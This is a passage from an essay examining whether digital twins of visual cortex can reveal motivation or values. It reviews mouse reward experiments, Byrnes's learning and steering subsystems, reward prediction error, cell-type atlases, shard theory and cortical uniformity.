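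In hungry mice, the food cue evoked strong responses in all three areas. After a meal, responses dropped in the postrhinal cortex and the amygdala, while those at the earlier stage depended much less on hunger. *Gating of visual processing by physiological need* (Burgess, Livneh and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in human brain scans, where hunger selectively strengthens responses to food images in the amygdala and in association cortex, which combines information from earlier areas.

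So the woman outside the bakery probably has much the same activity in V1 before and after lunch, and hunger probably makes more difference in later areas. This supports the objection's second premise, at least for early visual areas. A developer of twins could instead record from postrhinal cortex in hungry and fed mice, and those recordings would contain a signal related to motivation.

V1 responds to expected rewards but depends little on hunger, perhaps because it stores what a sight has led to in the past without tracking how much the animal wants that outcome now. In the reward experiments, the animals learned over many trials what a cue would lead to, whereas Burgess and colleagues changed how much the mice needed food at that moment. This interpretation is tentative because the experiments used different species, tasks and recording methods. If it's right, V1 mostly lacks information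 about current need, which is the part of value closest to motivation.

An animal's current needs can greatly change its behavior. In a second study from the same laboratory, mice on a restricted diet for 24 hours often kept looking for food even after seeing a cue for a mild foot shock, whereas fed mice prioritized avoiding the shock.

### Predicting how people feel about pictures

The most surprising evidence to the contrary comes from human emotion. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* summarizes work by Kragel and colleagues (2019), who built a vision network to sort video clips by which of 11 kinds of emotion they evoked. When people watched the clips, activity in occipital cortex, the visual region at the back of the brain, distinguished the 11 kinds better than activity elsewhere in cortex. A twin of human occipital cortex might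 therefore contain a good deal of information about what people feel.

A brain may not even be necessary. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 artificial vision networks, most of which had no training on emotion at all. They used 900 images that people had rated for arousal, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the image felt) and beauty, and another 562 rated for beauty alone. For each layer of each network, they fitted a regression that turned the layer's features into a prediction of the average rating, and tested it on images left out of the fit. Their score was

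explainable variance explained = r² / r²_split

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and r_split measures how well the average ratings of one half of the raters agree with those of the other half. The 72 networks trained to recognize objects in a standard image collection averaged 0.535, and the best network that had learned only from images reached 0.729. Later layers did better than earlier ones, and no untrained network beat its trained counterpart.

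Conwell and colleagues have a point when they argue that perception shapes feelings more than many psychological theories imply. Much of what people agree on in their reactions to pictures can be predicted from a weighted sum of visual features that a network learned for another purpose. Much of the sorting of pictures by the feelings they evoke could therefore be complete before later circuits turn sights into feelings.

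But the score doesn't explain why anyone cares about the pictures. People rated them on a scale from 0 to 7. Suppose another population had exactly reversed feelings and gave a rating of 7 − y wherever these people gave y. Refitting the regression would flip the sign of every weight and turn each prediction p into 7 − p. The correlation r would stay the same, and so would the score. The network's features distinguish the pictures, but the regression gets the direction of the feelings from the ratings, just as the readout weights w for the mouse had to come from behavioral measurements.

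The averages also leave out most of what motivation depends on. They combine the ratings of hungry people and people who have just eaten into a single number for a photograph of a cake. Individuals differed a lot, with a typical rater's arousal ratings correlating at only 0.48 with the average of everyone else's. The networks were worst at predicting valence, the rating closest to liking, with a mean score of 0.45. Their valence predictions matched the group average better than only 17 percent of individual raters did, compared with 78 percent for arousal.

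### Where the signal comes from and what it does

Even if occipital cortex separates emotions well, the brain may evaluate them elsewhere. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* discusses the reentry hypothesis, on which structures such as the amygdala evaluate a picture and send signals back to visual cortex. But the paper's networks came to respond selectively to emotional pictures without an amygdala to send feedback, which suggests that visual processing alone can produce this selectivity. Both accounts could be true, and brain scans are too slow to distinguish them easily because they combine activity from the first response to a picture with any feedback that follows a fraction of a second later.

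The rat experiments provide clearer evidence about reward timing. According to *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, a review, input from the basal forebrain that releases acetylcholine affects how V1 learns the delay between a cue and a reward, but not how it expresses a delay the animal has already learned. In an experiment described in *Vision* (2015), activating this input with light was enough to train reward timing in V1. So V1 seems to learn and store the delay, while another region provides the signal that triggers the learning. A twin could capture the stored delay but not why a drop of water counts as a reward, because that is determined before the signal reaches V1.

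The review also mentions neurons in macaque V1 that signal value and respond strongly to attention. Animals attend to what they value, so the effects of value and attention are easy to confuse in a recording. Attention might explain the whole value signal in some of these cells.

Several groups have silenced visual cortex to see how this affects an animal's choices. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, researchers switched off parts of mouse cortex with 25-millisecond laser pulses. Silencing visual cortex harmed performance only if the pulse came no later than 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared. For a frontal area the cutoff was 174 milliseconds, and the mice typically chose at about 273 milliseconds. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* reports that mice performed at chance when researchers silenced visual cortex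 before the picture appeared, and that about 80 milliseconds of activity there was enough to tell pictures apart.

These experiments show that the mice needed visual cortex to see, but not that they needed a value signal in it, because silencing the area removes visual information along with any value signal. Reward timing is the best candidate for a signal that does affect behavior, because other research, as Monk and colleagues note, has linked it to when animals act to collect a reward. That would give V1 a part in deciding when to act, but not necessarily in deciding what is worth acting for. To test whether it has that second role, an experimenter would have to change the value-related activity while leaving the mouse able to tell the pictures apart.

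### What a better recording would look like

We could learn something about value from a model of sensory cortex if it were trained on recordings from animals whose wants changed during the experiment. A model can't learn about value from passive viewing, because the pictures have no consequences for the animal and nobody varies the animal's needs.

To check for value signals, experimenters could train mice to expect food after picture A and nothing after picture B. They would record from each mouse when it is hungry and when it is fed, then reverse the rule so that food follows B instead of A. The table shows how four idealized neurons would respond to picture A.

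| What the neuron tracks | Hungry, A brings food, mouse licks | Fed, A brings food, mouse licks anyway | Hungry, A no longer brings food, mouse doesn't lick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of picture A | High | High | High |
| Licking | High | High | Low |
| Hunger in general | High | Low | High |
| The value of picture A | High | Low | Low |

Each row has a different pattern, so comparing all three conditions can distinguish explanations that no single condition could. The middle column is the control that Meshulam and colleagues suggested, with food in place of water. Real neurons will combine several of these properties, and a fed mouse may lick less vigorously, so the analysis would have to measure licking and estimate how much each factor contributes.

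The order of the conditions also matters. If a mouse always starts a session hungry and ends it full, its hunger changes along with its tiredness and slow drift in the recording equipment. In the brain-wide map, the mice became slower and less accurate toward the end of a session. Recording some sessions with the mouse fed from the start would help separate these effects.

Then the mice need a real choice, such as between A and B, or between a food picture and one that also predicts a mild shock. Researchers can use these choices to measure how much a mouse wants something, compare that measure across days, and check the neural signal against it. If a neuron's activity falls after a meal but the mouse picks the food picture as often as before, the neuron probably isn't tracking value.

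Twins trained on passive viewing could help in this experiment because they estimate how neurons respond to a picture when nothing is at stake. Subtracting that estimate from the recorded response would leave whatever the picture, the pupils and the running speed don't explain. The remainder would also include the twin's errors, which would be large at current accuracy. But when the experimenters reverse the rule, a value signal should switch from A to B, while errors about a picture's appearance should stay the same. If the signal did switch, and disturbing it changed which picture the mice chose without making them worse at telling the two apart, visual cortex would have a larger role in motivation than the objection allows.

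## Check where the brain computes motivation

Rat V1 can learn when a reward will arrive, but the signal that triggers this learning comes from another region. The objection's second premise is that goals, too, form largely outside the early and mid-level sensory areas. Byrnes has the most detailed theory of where they form. Some of it is standard neuroscience, but his account of human social values is still mostly conjecture.

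### Learning and steering

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience, like a neural network that starts with random weights. He calls these regions the learning subsystem and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Mineault and colleagues cite his rough estimate that they make up 96 percent of the brain.

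Most of the rest is the steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely determined by genes. They produce innate reactions and supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

Marblestone explains in Asterisk that a general learning system can learn almost anything, so an animal also needs something else to determine what it learns. A squirrel's learning subsystem has much the same structure as a person's, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other. On Byrnes's theory, this is largely because the two species find different things rewarding.

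Byrnes thinks that compassion and a sense of fairness depend on innate drives, as animal urges do, and that explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, arise from the two subsystems working together. The two subsystems therefore don't correspond to animal urges and higher aims. If he is right, even a perfect model of the entire cortex would lack part of the mechanism that produces goals.

### How a learned concept triggers an innate reaction

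One difficulty with the theory is that genes lay down the steering circuits before birth, so those circuits can't refer to anything a person learns later. In Marblestone's example of the embarrassed scientist, no gene could specify which cortical neurons would come to represent the colleague he admires. Marblestone relates this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

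Byrnes's answer is a set of learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. He expects to find them mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction from whatever the cortex is doing:

1. The cortex settles on a thought, such as "I'm about to eat candy".
2. Hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors receive this activity as input. One predicts a sweet taste, others predict goosebumps, tears or flight, and one predicts how good or bad the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence.
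3. The steering circuits combine these predictions with information about pain, hunger and other bodily states. They then produce reactions and a final valence. A thought with high valence persists and can guide action, while a thought with low valence gives way to another.
4. The reactions that actually occurred serve as the correct answers, and each Thought Assessor adjusts its connections to predict them better next time.

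A simple version of such a predictor is

p = w · x

where x is a list of cortical activities, w is a list of weights and p is the predicted reaction. If the steering circuits then produce a reaction of strength s, the weights change by

w ← w + α(s − p)x

where α sets the speed of learning. The weights do the same job as those in the two-neuron example, where they turned visual responses into values. On Byrnes's theory, w belongs to connections into the striatum and amygdala, and s comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. A twin of visual cortex contains neither.

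Suppose x has two entries, one active when an admired colleague is watching and one active when the scientist is in the seminar room. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. He makes a mistake in the room in front of the colleague and has a strong innate reaction, so s is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. The next day he sits in the room without the colleague and has no reaction, so s is 0. The prediction of 0.5 was too high, and the room's weight falls to 0.25. If these two kinds of day keep alternating, the colleague's weight approaches 1 and the room's approaches 0. The brain has linked a learned concept to an innate reaction, although the circuits behind the reaction contain no concept of a colleague.

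This arithmetic doesn't explain why the innate reaction occurred the first time. For laughter, Marblestone describes a fairly concrete answer from Byrnes, who proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus respond to signs of mild danger when there is no sign of serious trouble, as when someone tickles a baby or plays peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which situations tend to precede the reaction, and over the years these come to include awkward remarks and clever jokes. Marblestone says researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.

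Shame is harder to explain because it depends on what someone else thinks. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for cues such as faces and voices switch on a signal that another person is present or in mind. This signal briefly disconnects the cortex's model of feelings from our own bodies, so any feeling the cortex represents then is probably the other person's. The steering circuits can then make it rewarding when someone we like feels pleasure. If that person is thinking about us, the same mechanism makes it rewarding to be liked or admired.

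Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but the specific social circuits he proposes "much more new and speculative". He is therefore more confident about why people fear spiders than about why they care what happens to each other, though the second question matters far more for alignment. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

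Fruit flies provide some independent support for the idea of many separate training signals. Marblestone notes that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each connected to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning associations. This suggests that evolution can build several assessors into one brain, but it is much weaker evidence that a human striatum contains thousands of them.

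### Learning from a reward and calculating one

Neuroscientists know much more about how brains learn from rewards than about how they produce them. The central idea is reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In a standard model,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, V estimates the future reward from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. After each step, the estimate for the current situation changes by αδ. Many dopamine neurons behave much as this model predicts. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Mineault and colleagues call the link between reinforcement learning and the brain's reward circuits one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

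Suppose a piece of bread gives a reward of 8, nothing follows it, and α is 0.5. At first the animal expects nothing, so the error is 8 and the estimate rises to 4. The next piece produces an error of 4 and raises the estimate to 6. Eventually the animal expects the full 8 and the error disappears. If an insult gave a reward of 8, the animal would learn to seek out insults according to the same equations. We could therefore understand the learning rule completely and still not know why bread is rewarding and insults aren't.

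Recording dopamine neurons doesn't fully solve this, because a meal the animal fully expects and a moment when nothing happens both produce an error of 0. To recover r, a researcher also has to know what the animal expected. Mineault and colleagues think it may be possible to work backward from the errors to r, but they warn that the signals differ among neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

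They also list several ways in which real rewards differ from the fixed r of the textbook model. Rewards are internal, since the animal's brain determines how rewarding the experimenter's juice is. They have many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition. They are also homeostatic, so they shrink as the animal meets its needs. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but food never quite does, perhaps because the body can store fat but not much water. Rewards also change with age and social setting, so even one person doesn't keep the same reward function for life.

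Byrnes often uses an experiment that shows how quickly a need can change behavior. Rats learned that a cue predicted a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they avoided it. When researchers later made the rats deficient in salt, they approached the cue before tasting the salt again. Learning from past rewards would have kept them away, since every squirt had been unpleasant. Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt, and steering circuits that register salt deficiency overrode the learned valence. Other explanations are possible, but all of them require a signal about the state of the body as well as a memory of the cue.

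Mineault and colleagues say it is an open question how abstract things such as money become rewarding. They find the literature on how brains represent innate rewards "surprisingly sparse", with songbirds a notable exception. The objection that sensory twins omit the calculation of reward is well founded, but nobody has a complete model of that calculation.

### What the cell atlases show

The newest evidence for Byrnes's division comes from catalogs of cell types. Biologists can now measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells and group cells with similar patterns. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) sorted about 4 million cells from adult mouse brains into 5,322 clusters. The lower part of the brain had more types of neurons than the upper part, which includes the cortex. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the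 whole mouse brain* mapped about 10 million cells in place, found more than 5,000 clusters of neurons, and also reported lower diversity in the cortex and striatum.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko helped produce another of these atlases, which appeared as Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the atlases to argue for the learning and steering subsystems. They compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types there, and describe the relationship as a power law:

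number of types = k × (number of neurons)^β

They argue that the exponent β is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. Suppose β were 0.2 in a learning region and 1.2 in a steering region, values chosen only for illustration. With 100 times as many neurons, the learning region would have about 2.5 times as many cell types, and the steering region about 250 times as many.

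Chen and Macosko propose that cortex works like a general-purpose learning machine, so evolution could enlarge it by adding copies of the same parts. The human lineage's cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years. Each innate behavior, by contrast, needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, uses dozens of muscles in a precise order and must be coordinated with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where programmers have to write out every special case.

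The greater variety of cells in the deep brain is well established in mice, but its connection to motivation is less certain. A circuit can have many specialized cells without having anything to do with goals. The retina, as Chen and Macosko point out, has dozens of cell types in precise arrangements, and it serves vision. The circuit for swallowing produces a reflex. So the atlases are good evidence that genes specify deep-brain circuits in detail, but weaker evidence that those circuits make up a reward function.

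The steering subsystem also doesn't exactly match the most diverse regions. Chen and Macosko include the pallidum, a structure near the striatum, in it, but the atlas of 10 million cells groups the pallidum with the less diverse regions. They count the thalamus among the most diverse areas but leave it out of their list of steering regions. Although the cell counts are independent of Byrnes's theory, Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them isn't independent support for it, since they credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help during the writing.

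### Social needs and a second visual system

Experiments on particular circuits bear more directly on motivation. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus involved in a state resembling loneliness. Isolation produces this unpleasant state, which makes the mouse seek company and interact more when it rejoins others. This social need works somewhat like hunger. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's drive state with social contact to control mating.

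Chen and Macosko list further cases in which stimulating specific groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseated. They also cite patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. The human cases are few, and electrical current can spread along nerve fibers to distant regions. In a case of déjà vu on the same list, doctors stimulated an area that included the fornix, a bundle of fibers connected to the hippocampus, which stores memories. Being ashamed of something also requires a learned idea of what one did, in addition to the feeling of shame.

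Vision has its own route into the steering subsystem. The superior colliculus in the midbrain responds quickly to movement, faces and threats. Byrnes argues that evolution would keep this second system alongside visual cortex because its detectors can have fixed positions and fixed connections. To a mouse, for example, a dark shape that expands overhead often means a diving bird. If visual cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to that shape, so they can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit.

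These detectors are crude. Byrnes thinks they respond to simple blobs and patterns of motion, so a spider detector would also react to a centipede and might miss a spider that sits still. He isn't certain that all of them are in the superior colliculus, and suggests a neighboring nucleus as an alternative. The region can fairly be called mostly innate, but it isn't completely fixed, since Baruchin and colleagues found that a recent reward changes how its neurons respond to pictures.

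If Byrnes is right, some of the sights that matter most to an animal affect its drives without passing through visual cortex. A digital twin of V1 could perfectly predict V1's response to the expanding shape without modeling any of the circuit that makes the mouse run. A twin of the superior colliculus would come closer to modeling that circuit, even though it would also be a sensory model.

For this reason, Marblestone and Payne complain in their essay for IFP that existing wiring maps of cortical fragments are "scientifically dazzling" but leave out the deep structures behind reward. A cubic millimeter is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, but even a map of all of visual cortex would leave out those structures. According to the essay, nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

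The NeuroAI roadmap notes that most of the brain's cell-type diversity is in subcortical regions, and that these probably represent the brain's loss functions.

### Accounts that put adult values in cortex

Other researchers put much more weight on what the cortex learns. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory holds that human values are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and are active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Because the smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts will then have more influence on what the person does in similar situations.

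If shard theory is right, two people with identical reward circuits could have quite different values because they had different experiences, and you couldn't work out what either of them cared about from a complete map of the hypothalamus. Byrnes could accept much of this, since his Thought Assessors also learn from experience, but shard theory focuses less on the source of the reward and more on what the brain learns from it.

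Beren Millidge goes further in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), arguing that human values are mostly concepts that people absorb from language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives. People constantly discuss right and wrong, so a brain that learns to predict what others say and do will develop clear concepts of values. Praise and blame then attach good or bad associations to those concepts, and the prefrontal cortex turns some of them into habits of thought.

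Millidge uses this picture to explain how opinions spread. Suppose the brain represents each concept as two numbers and computes its value with the weights (10, 0). A cause that someone already supports is represented as (1, 0) and has a value of 10. An unrelated policy is represented as (0.1, 0.9) and has a value of 1. If the person's friends keep mentioning the two together, the brain may start to represent the policy more like the cause, say as (0.6, 0.6). The policy then has a value of 6, although the weights haven't changed and the person has learned nothing about its merits.

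Here, values change because the cortical representation changes, not because the weights do, as in the two-neuron example. Studying reward circuits alone would therefore miss the cause. Proponents of cortical models could fairly cite this in support of their work.

Byrnes and Millidge would explain differently why a woman keeps her religious fast outside a bakery. Byrnes would trace her resolve to innate drives, perhaps including the drive to be admired. He argues that any chain of reasons has to end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that a reinforcement learner whose reward is always zero would never come to care about justice. Millidge thinks that rewards are sparse once people have met their basic needs, so the brain can plan based on what a person like this should do, which it learns mostly from culture. He adds that the cortex sends signals to the dopamine system, so a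 learned ideal can itself produce rewards.

Byrnes's argument shows that a reinforcement learner needs some reward, but not how much of an adult's values the reward determines. The variety of human religions and moralities suggests that culture determines a good deal. But people in very different cultures care about friendship, status and their children, which is what you'd expect if innate drives limit what culture can teach. Neither writer has an experiment that shows how much innate drives and culture each contribute. Millidge calls his account highly speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", and says that Byrnes and shard theory heavily inspired it.

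The strongest evidence that the cortex helps compute motivation comes from recordings of neurons. Millidge points out that researchers have found neurons in prefrontal cortex that represent the values of actions and situations, as well as recent rewards. He also links the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the nearby medial prefrontal cortex to personality and the regulation of emotion. Mineault and colleagues suggest that higher cortical areas may learn to compute features of the world that then feed into the dopamine system as rewards. The brain therefore does not compute motivation only below the cortex.

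The objection's premise concerns only early and mid-level sensory areas, and none of these accounts puts goals there. Millidge describes the sensory cortices as systems that learn to compress raw input into a model of the world, without training on reward. He suggests that values may reside in language areas and prefrontal cortex. People born blind provide further evidence, since they form friendships, ambitions and moral convictions much as sighted people do. This shows that values can form without sight, but it doesn't prove that visual cortex is irrelevant, because in blind people it often takes on other functions.

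### Which region does the proposal cover?

A reviewer should check which brain regions were recorded before reading any claims about goals or values. The table lists what a model of each region could plausibly reveal.

| Region | What a model could reveal about motivation | What is well supported | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V4 | Which sights an animal can tell apart and act on | Detailed visual responses, and reward timing in V1 | Any role in deciding what is worth wanting |
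| Superior colliculus | Which sights trigger innate reactions | Fast responses to movement and threats | The exact location of each innate detector |
| Striatum and amygdala | What outcomes an animal expects | Learning from reward prediction errors | Hundreds or thousands of separate Thought Assessors |
| Orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex | How an animal values its options | Neurons that track value | How these neurons support moral values |
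| Hypothalamus and brainstem | What an animal currently needs | Circuits for thirst and social need in rodents | The circuits behind human compassion and shame |

The later visual areas are a borderline case. Someone who has learned to fear spiders may also flinch at a centipede, because the two produce similar activity in visual cortex and the same learned weights apply to both. A good model of those areas could help predict which other sights would trigger the fear. But we would first have to measure the person's reaction to spiders, and the model couldn't explain why spiders became frightening.

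## Check whether findings carry over to other brain regions

Most existing twins model visual cortex, while the cortical areas best known for representing value are at the front of the brain. Using a visual twin to learn about goals therefore requires a reason to expect its findings to carry over to those frontal areas. The usual reason is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of cortex share much the same circuit and learning method.

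### The argument from a repeating circuit

Neuroscientists can control what an animal sees much more precisely than what it wants. If the whole cortex works the same way, it makes sense to learn how it works in visual areas, where experiments are easiest, and then apply the findings to frontal areas. The argument is strongest when combined with Millidge's view that adult values are mostly concepts the cortex has learned. If the cortex stores the concept of fairness in the same format as the concept of a face, researchers who learned to read that format in visual areas could use the same methods to read values.

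Byrnes accepts the premise of this argument but rejects its conclusion. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), he writes that someone who understood one area of six-layered cortex really well would be most of the way to understanding any other area.

The people who build twins have made narrower claims. Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) argue in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* that brains handle new situations better than artificial networks because they have better inductive biases, the features of a learning system, such as its architecture and learning rule, that determine what it concludes from limited data. Four of the five authors later worked on the 2025 mouse twin. The whole cortex might well share good biases, but the paper is about generalization, and a system can generalize well whatever its goal.

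In Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, Tolias's laboratory says it aims to capture how brains process visual information, partly to improve computer vision. Tolias also told Stanford Medicine (2025) that he expects digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain" eventually. The US intelligence agency IARPA funded MICrONS hoping to use the cortex's algorithms in machine learning. Mineault and colleagues hope that a core trained on one area could become a basis for understanding higher areas. None of them argues that a repeating circuit would let a visual twin reveal what an animal or a person values, though Mineault and colleagues come closest. A defender of twins could make that argument, but would have to supply the step from understanding higher areas to identifying values.

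### Evidence that areas are alike

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the touch area of a cat's cortex and found that neurons along the same path tended to respond to the same kind of touch. He came to see these columns of neurons as a repeating unit. *How uniform is the neocortex?* recounts his 1978 proposal that a single general-purpose algorithm runs throughout the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He pointed out that areas for hearing, touch, movement and language look remarkably similar.

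Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin later proposed a standard wiring diagram, the canonical microcircuit, based on recordings from cat visual cortex. Input from the thalamus, the brain's main relay station, is fairly weak when it arrives. Local neurons excite each other and amplify it, while inhibitory neurons keep the activity from running away. A minimal version is

r = I + g · r, so r = I / (1 − g)

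where I is the input, r is the resulting activity and g is the net strength of the local feedback. If g is 0.8, the circuit makes its input five times stronger. The same equation would apply whether I came from the eye, the ear or a region that predicts food.

The most famous evidence comes from ferrets whose brains surgeons rewired just after birth. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the method. Surgeons damaged the superior colliculus, where many fibers from the eye normally end, and cut the fibers that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibers from the eye then grew into that part of the thalamus, which relayed visual signals to auditory cortex.

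Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in their review, *Against cortical reorganisation*, that patches of the grown ferrets' auditory cortex responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, as patches of V1 do. The sideways connections within this area also looked more like those of V1 than those of normal auditory cortex, although the surgeons hadn't touched the cortex itself.

In a later experiment, researchers rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the usual visual relay on that side had little effect on how well the ferrets detected light, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex made them much worse at it. The ferrets had therefore been using their auditory cortex to see.

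Makin and Krakauer draw weaker conclusions from the ferret experiments than is usual in textbooks. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so the experiment doesn't show that they could use the new preferences for angles. The two areas were also similar from the start, since both receive input from the thalamus in their fourth layer, amplify it locally and arrange their responses in maps. Makin and Krakauer call it "an open question" whether prefrontal cortex, which lacks these features of a primary sensory area, would have done the same with input from the eye. A defender of twins needs the result to hold for prefrontal cortex, but the ferret experiments only show vision moving from one sensory area to another.

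Studies of brain damage and blindness give similar results. Byrnes notes that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that cortical areas can take over each other's functions. Makin and Krakauer reply that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. When language does recover after damage to the left hemisphere, it relies on the matching areas of the right hemisphere, which already help with language in healthy people.

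Some researchers believe that the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other functions. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation at the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer point out that such stimulation spreads to other regions, and that the extra activity appears mostly in higher visual areas, which may respond to several senses in sighted people too. In all these cases, an area seems most able to take on a function similar to its original one.

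### Evidence that areas differ

According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of gene activity then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the detailed structures within them, such as V1's stripes of neurons that favor one eye.

By adulthood, the fourth layer, where the canonical microcircuit receives its main input, is prominent in V1 but thin or missing in some frontal areas. Much of a monkey's prefrontal cortex has this layer, but most of a mouse's frontal cortex doesn't, so visual and frontal cortex may differ more in mice, the species that most twins model. According to Byrnes, small cells in this layer mix incoming signals in many random combinations, which makes it easier for later neurons to learn from them. Areas without the layer would have to skip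 this step or do it elsewhere.

Frontal activity also changes more slowly. Neuroscientists measure this by asking how well a neuron's activity at one moment predicts its activity a little later. A common description is

C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/τ)

where C is the correlation between moments separated by a time Δ, and τ is the neuron's timescale. In recordings from macaques, τ tends to lengthen from sensory to frontal areas. Take 80 milliseconds for a sensory neuron and 300 for a frontal one, as an illustration. After 200 milliseconds the sensory neuron's correlation has fallen to 0.08, while the frontal neuron's is still 0.51. A frontal area can therefore hold on to information, such as what an animal is expecting, after the picture that prompted it has gone.

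Cell types also differ between regions. Researchers at the Allen Institute compared gene activity in mouse V1 and a frontal area involved in movement. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals to other regions, appeared in only one.

Byrnes treats the differences between cortical areas as settings of a single learning algorithm. He points out that cortex with three layers shades gradually into cortex with six, which you would expect from variations on one algorithm but not from two unrelated ones. There is no useful halfway point between, say, a program that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. The argument is reasonable, though he counts a lot as settings, including each area's large-scale connections and the errors it learns to reduce. Byrnes answered a prominent critic of cortical uniformity in *Gary Marcus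 vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), and has since added a warning that the post contains mistakes. He still feels strongly that uniformity is basically right, but acknowledges that opinions differ.

### Wiring, learning rules and learned content

People who disagree about whether brain areas are uniform often mean different things by "uniform." Two areas could share their wiring, meaning the pattern of connections among layers and cell types. They could share a learning rule, which determines how experience strengthens or weakens those connections. Or they could share learned content, meaning the connection strengths that experience has produced and the features neurons detect as a result.

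The evidence for shared wiring is fairly good, with the exceptions above. A shared learning rule is plausible, but neuroscientists haven't agreed on what it is. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, says a proposed rule must approximate a powerful general-purpose algorithm, run on circuits the brain is known to have, and come with a detailed explanation of how each part works. Marblestone, in *A lightly-edited email conversation*, suggested that asking what kinds of learning rules the brain has might be more useful than asking what it computes.

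Learned content is the least likely of the three to carry over, because it depends on what input each area receives and what the area has to do with that input. In the rewired ferrets, for example, neurons in the auditory cortex came to prefer edges at certain angles because the area received signals from the eye. A perfect twin of a normal ferret's auditory cortex, trained on responses to sound, would not have helped predict which neurons would prefer which angles. To the extent that the experiment supports a shared circuit, it also shows that the circuit doesn't determine what an area learns.

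A twin mostly captures what a brain has learned. The 512 features in the core of the 2025 mouse twin describe what visual neurons in trained, adult brains respond to. Its wiring and learning rule come from engineers. Wang and colleagues built the core from three-dimensional convolutions, which scan the video for patterns in space and time, and a long short-term memory network, a standard tool for processing sequences. Neither models cortical layers. The engineers adjusted the twin's weights to fit recordings, which is not how the mouse learned to see. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that twins of this kind will be "static snapshots" and that models of learning will probably need more data.

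One result gives good reason to think that a twin can reveal more than content. In the MICrONS mouse, a neuron's readout weights helped predict which other neurons it connected to, beyond what their physical closeness could explain. The weights also predicted which of 11 excitatory cell types a neuron belonged to with 32 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent for guessing. If the same relationship between function and wiring held in frontal cortex, that would be a finding about the cortex as a whole. The MICrONS volume contains only visual areas, so we can't use it to test this.

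### How far have twins transferred?

The best evidence of transfer comes from applying a model to new animals. Wang and colleagues froze the core trained on eight mice and reused it for new mice, fitting only the parts that handle gaze, arousal and individual neurons. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the median normalized correlation for drifting striped patches exceeded 0.55. Models trained on the new mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Mineault and colleagues put the time needed at 76 minutes, the most training video that any of these mice watched.

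The same method helped with the MICrONS mouse, where recording time was short. Models trained on a single session reached medians of 0.48 to 0.65, lower than models with the shared core. So mice have visual systems similar enough that a model trained on some saves a lot of work in modeling others.

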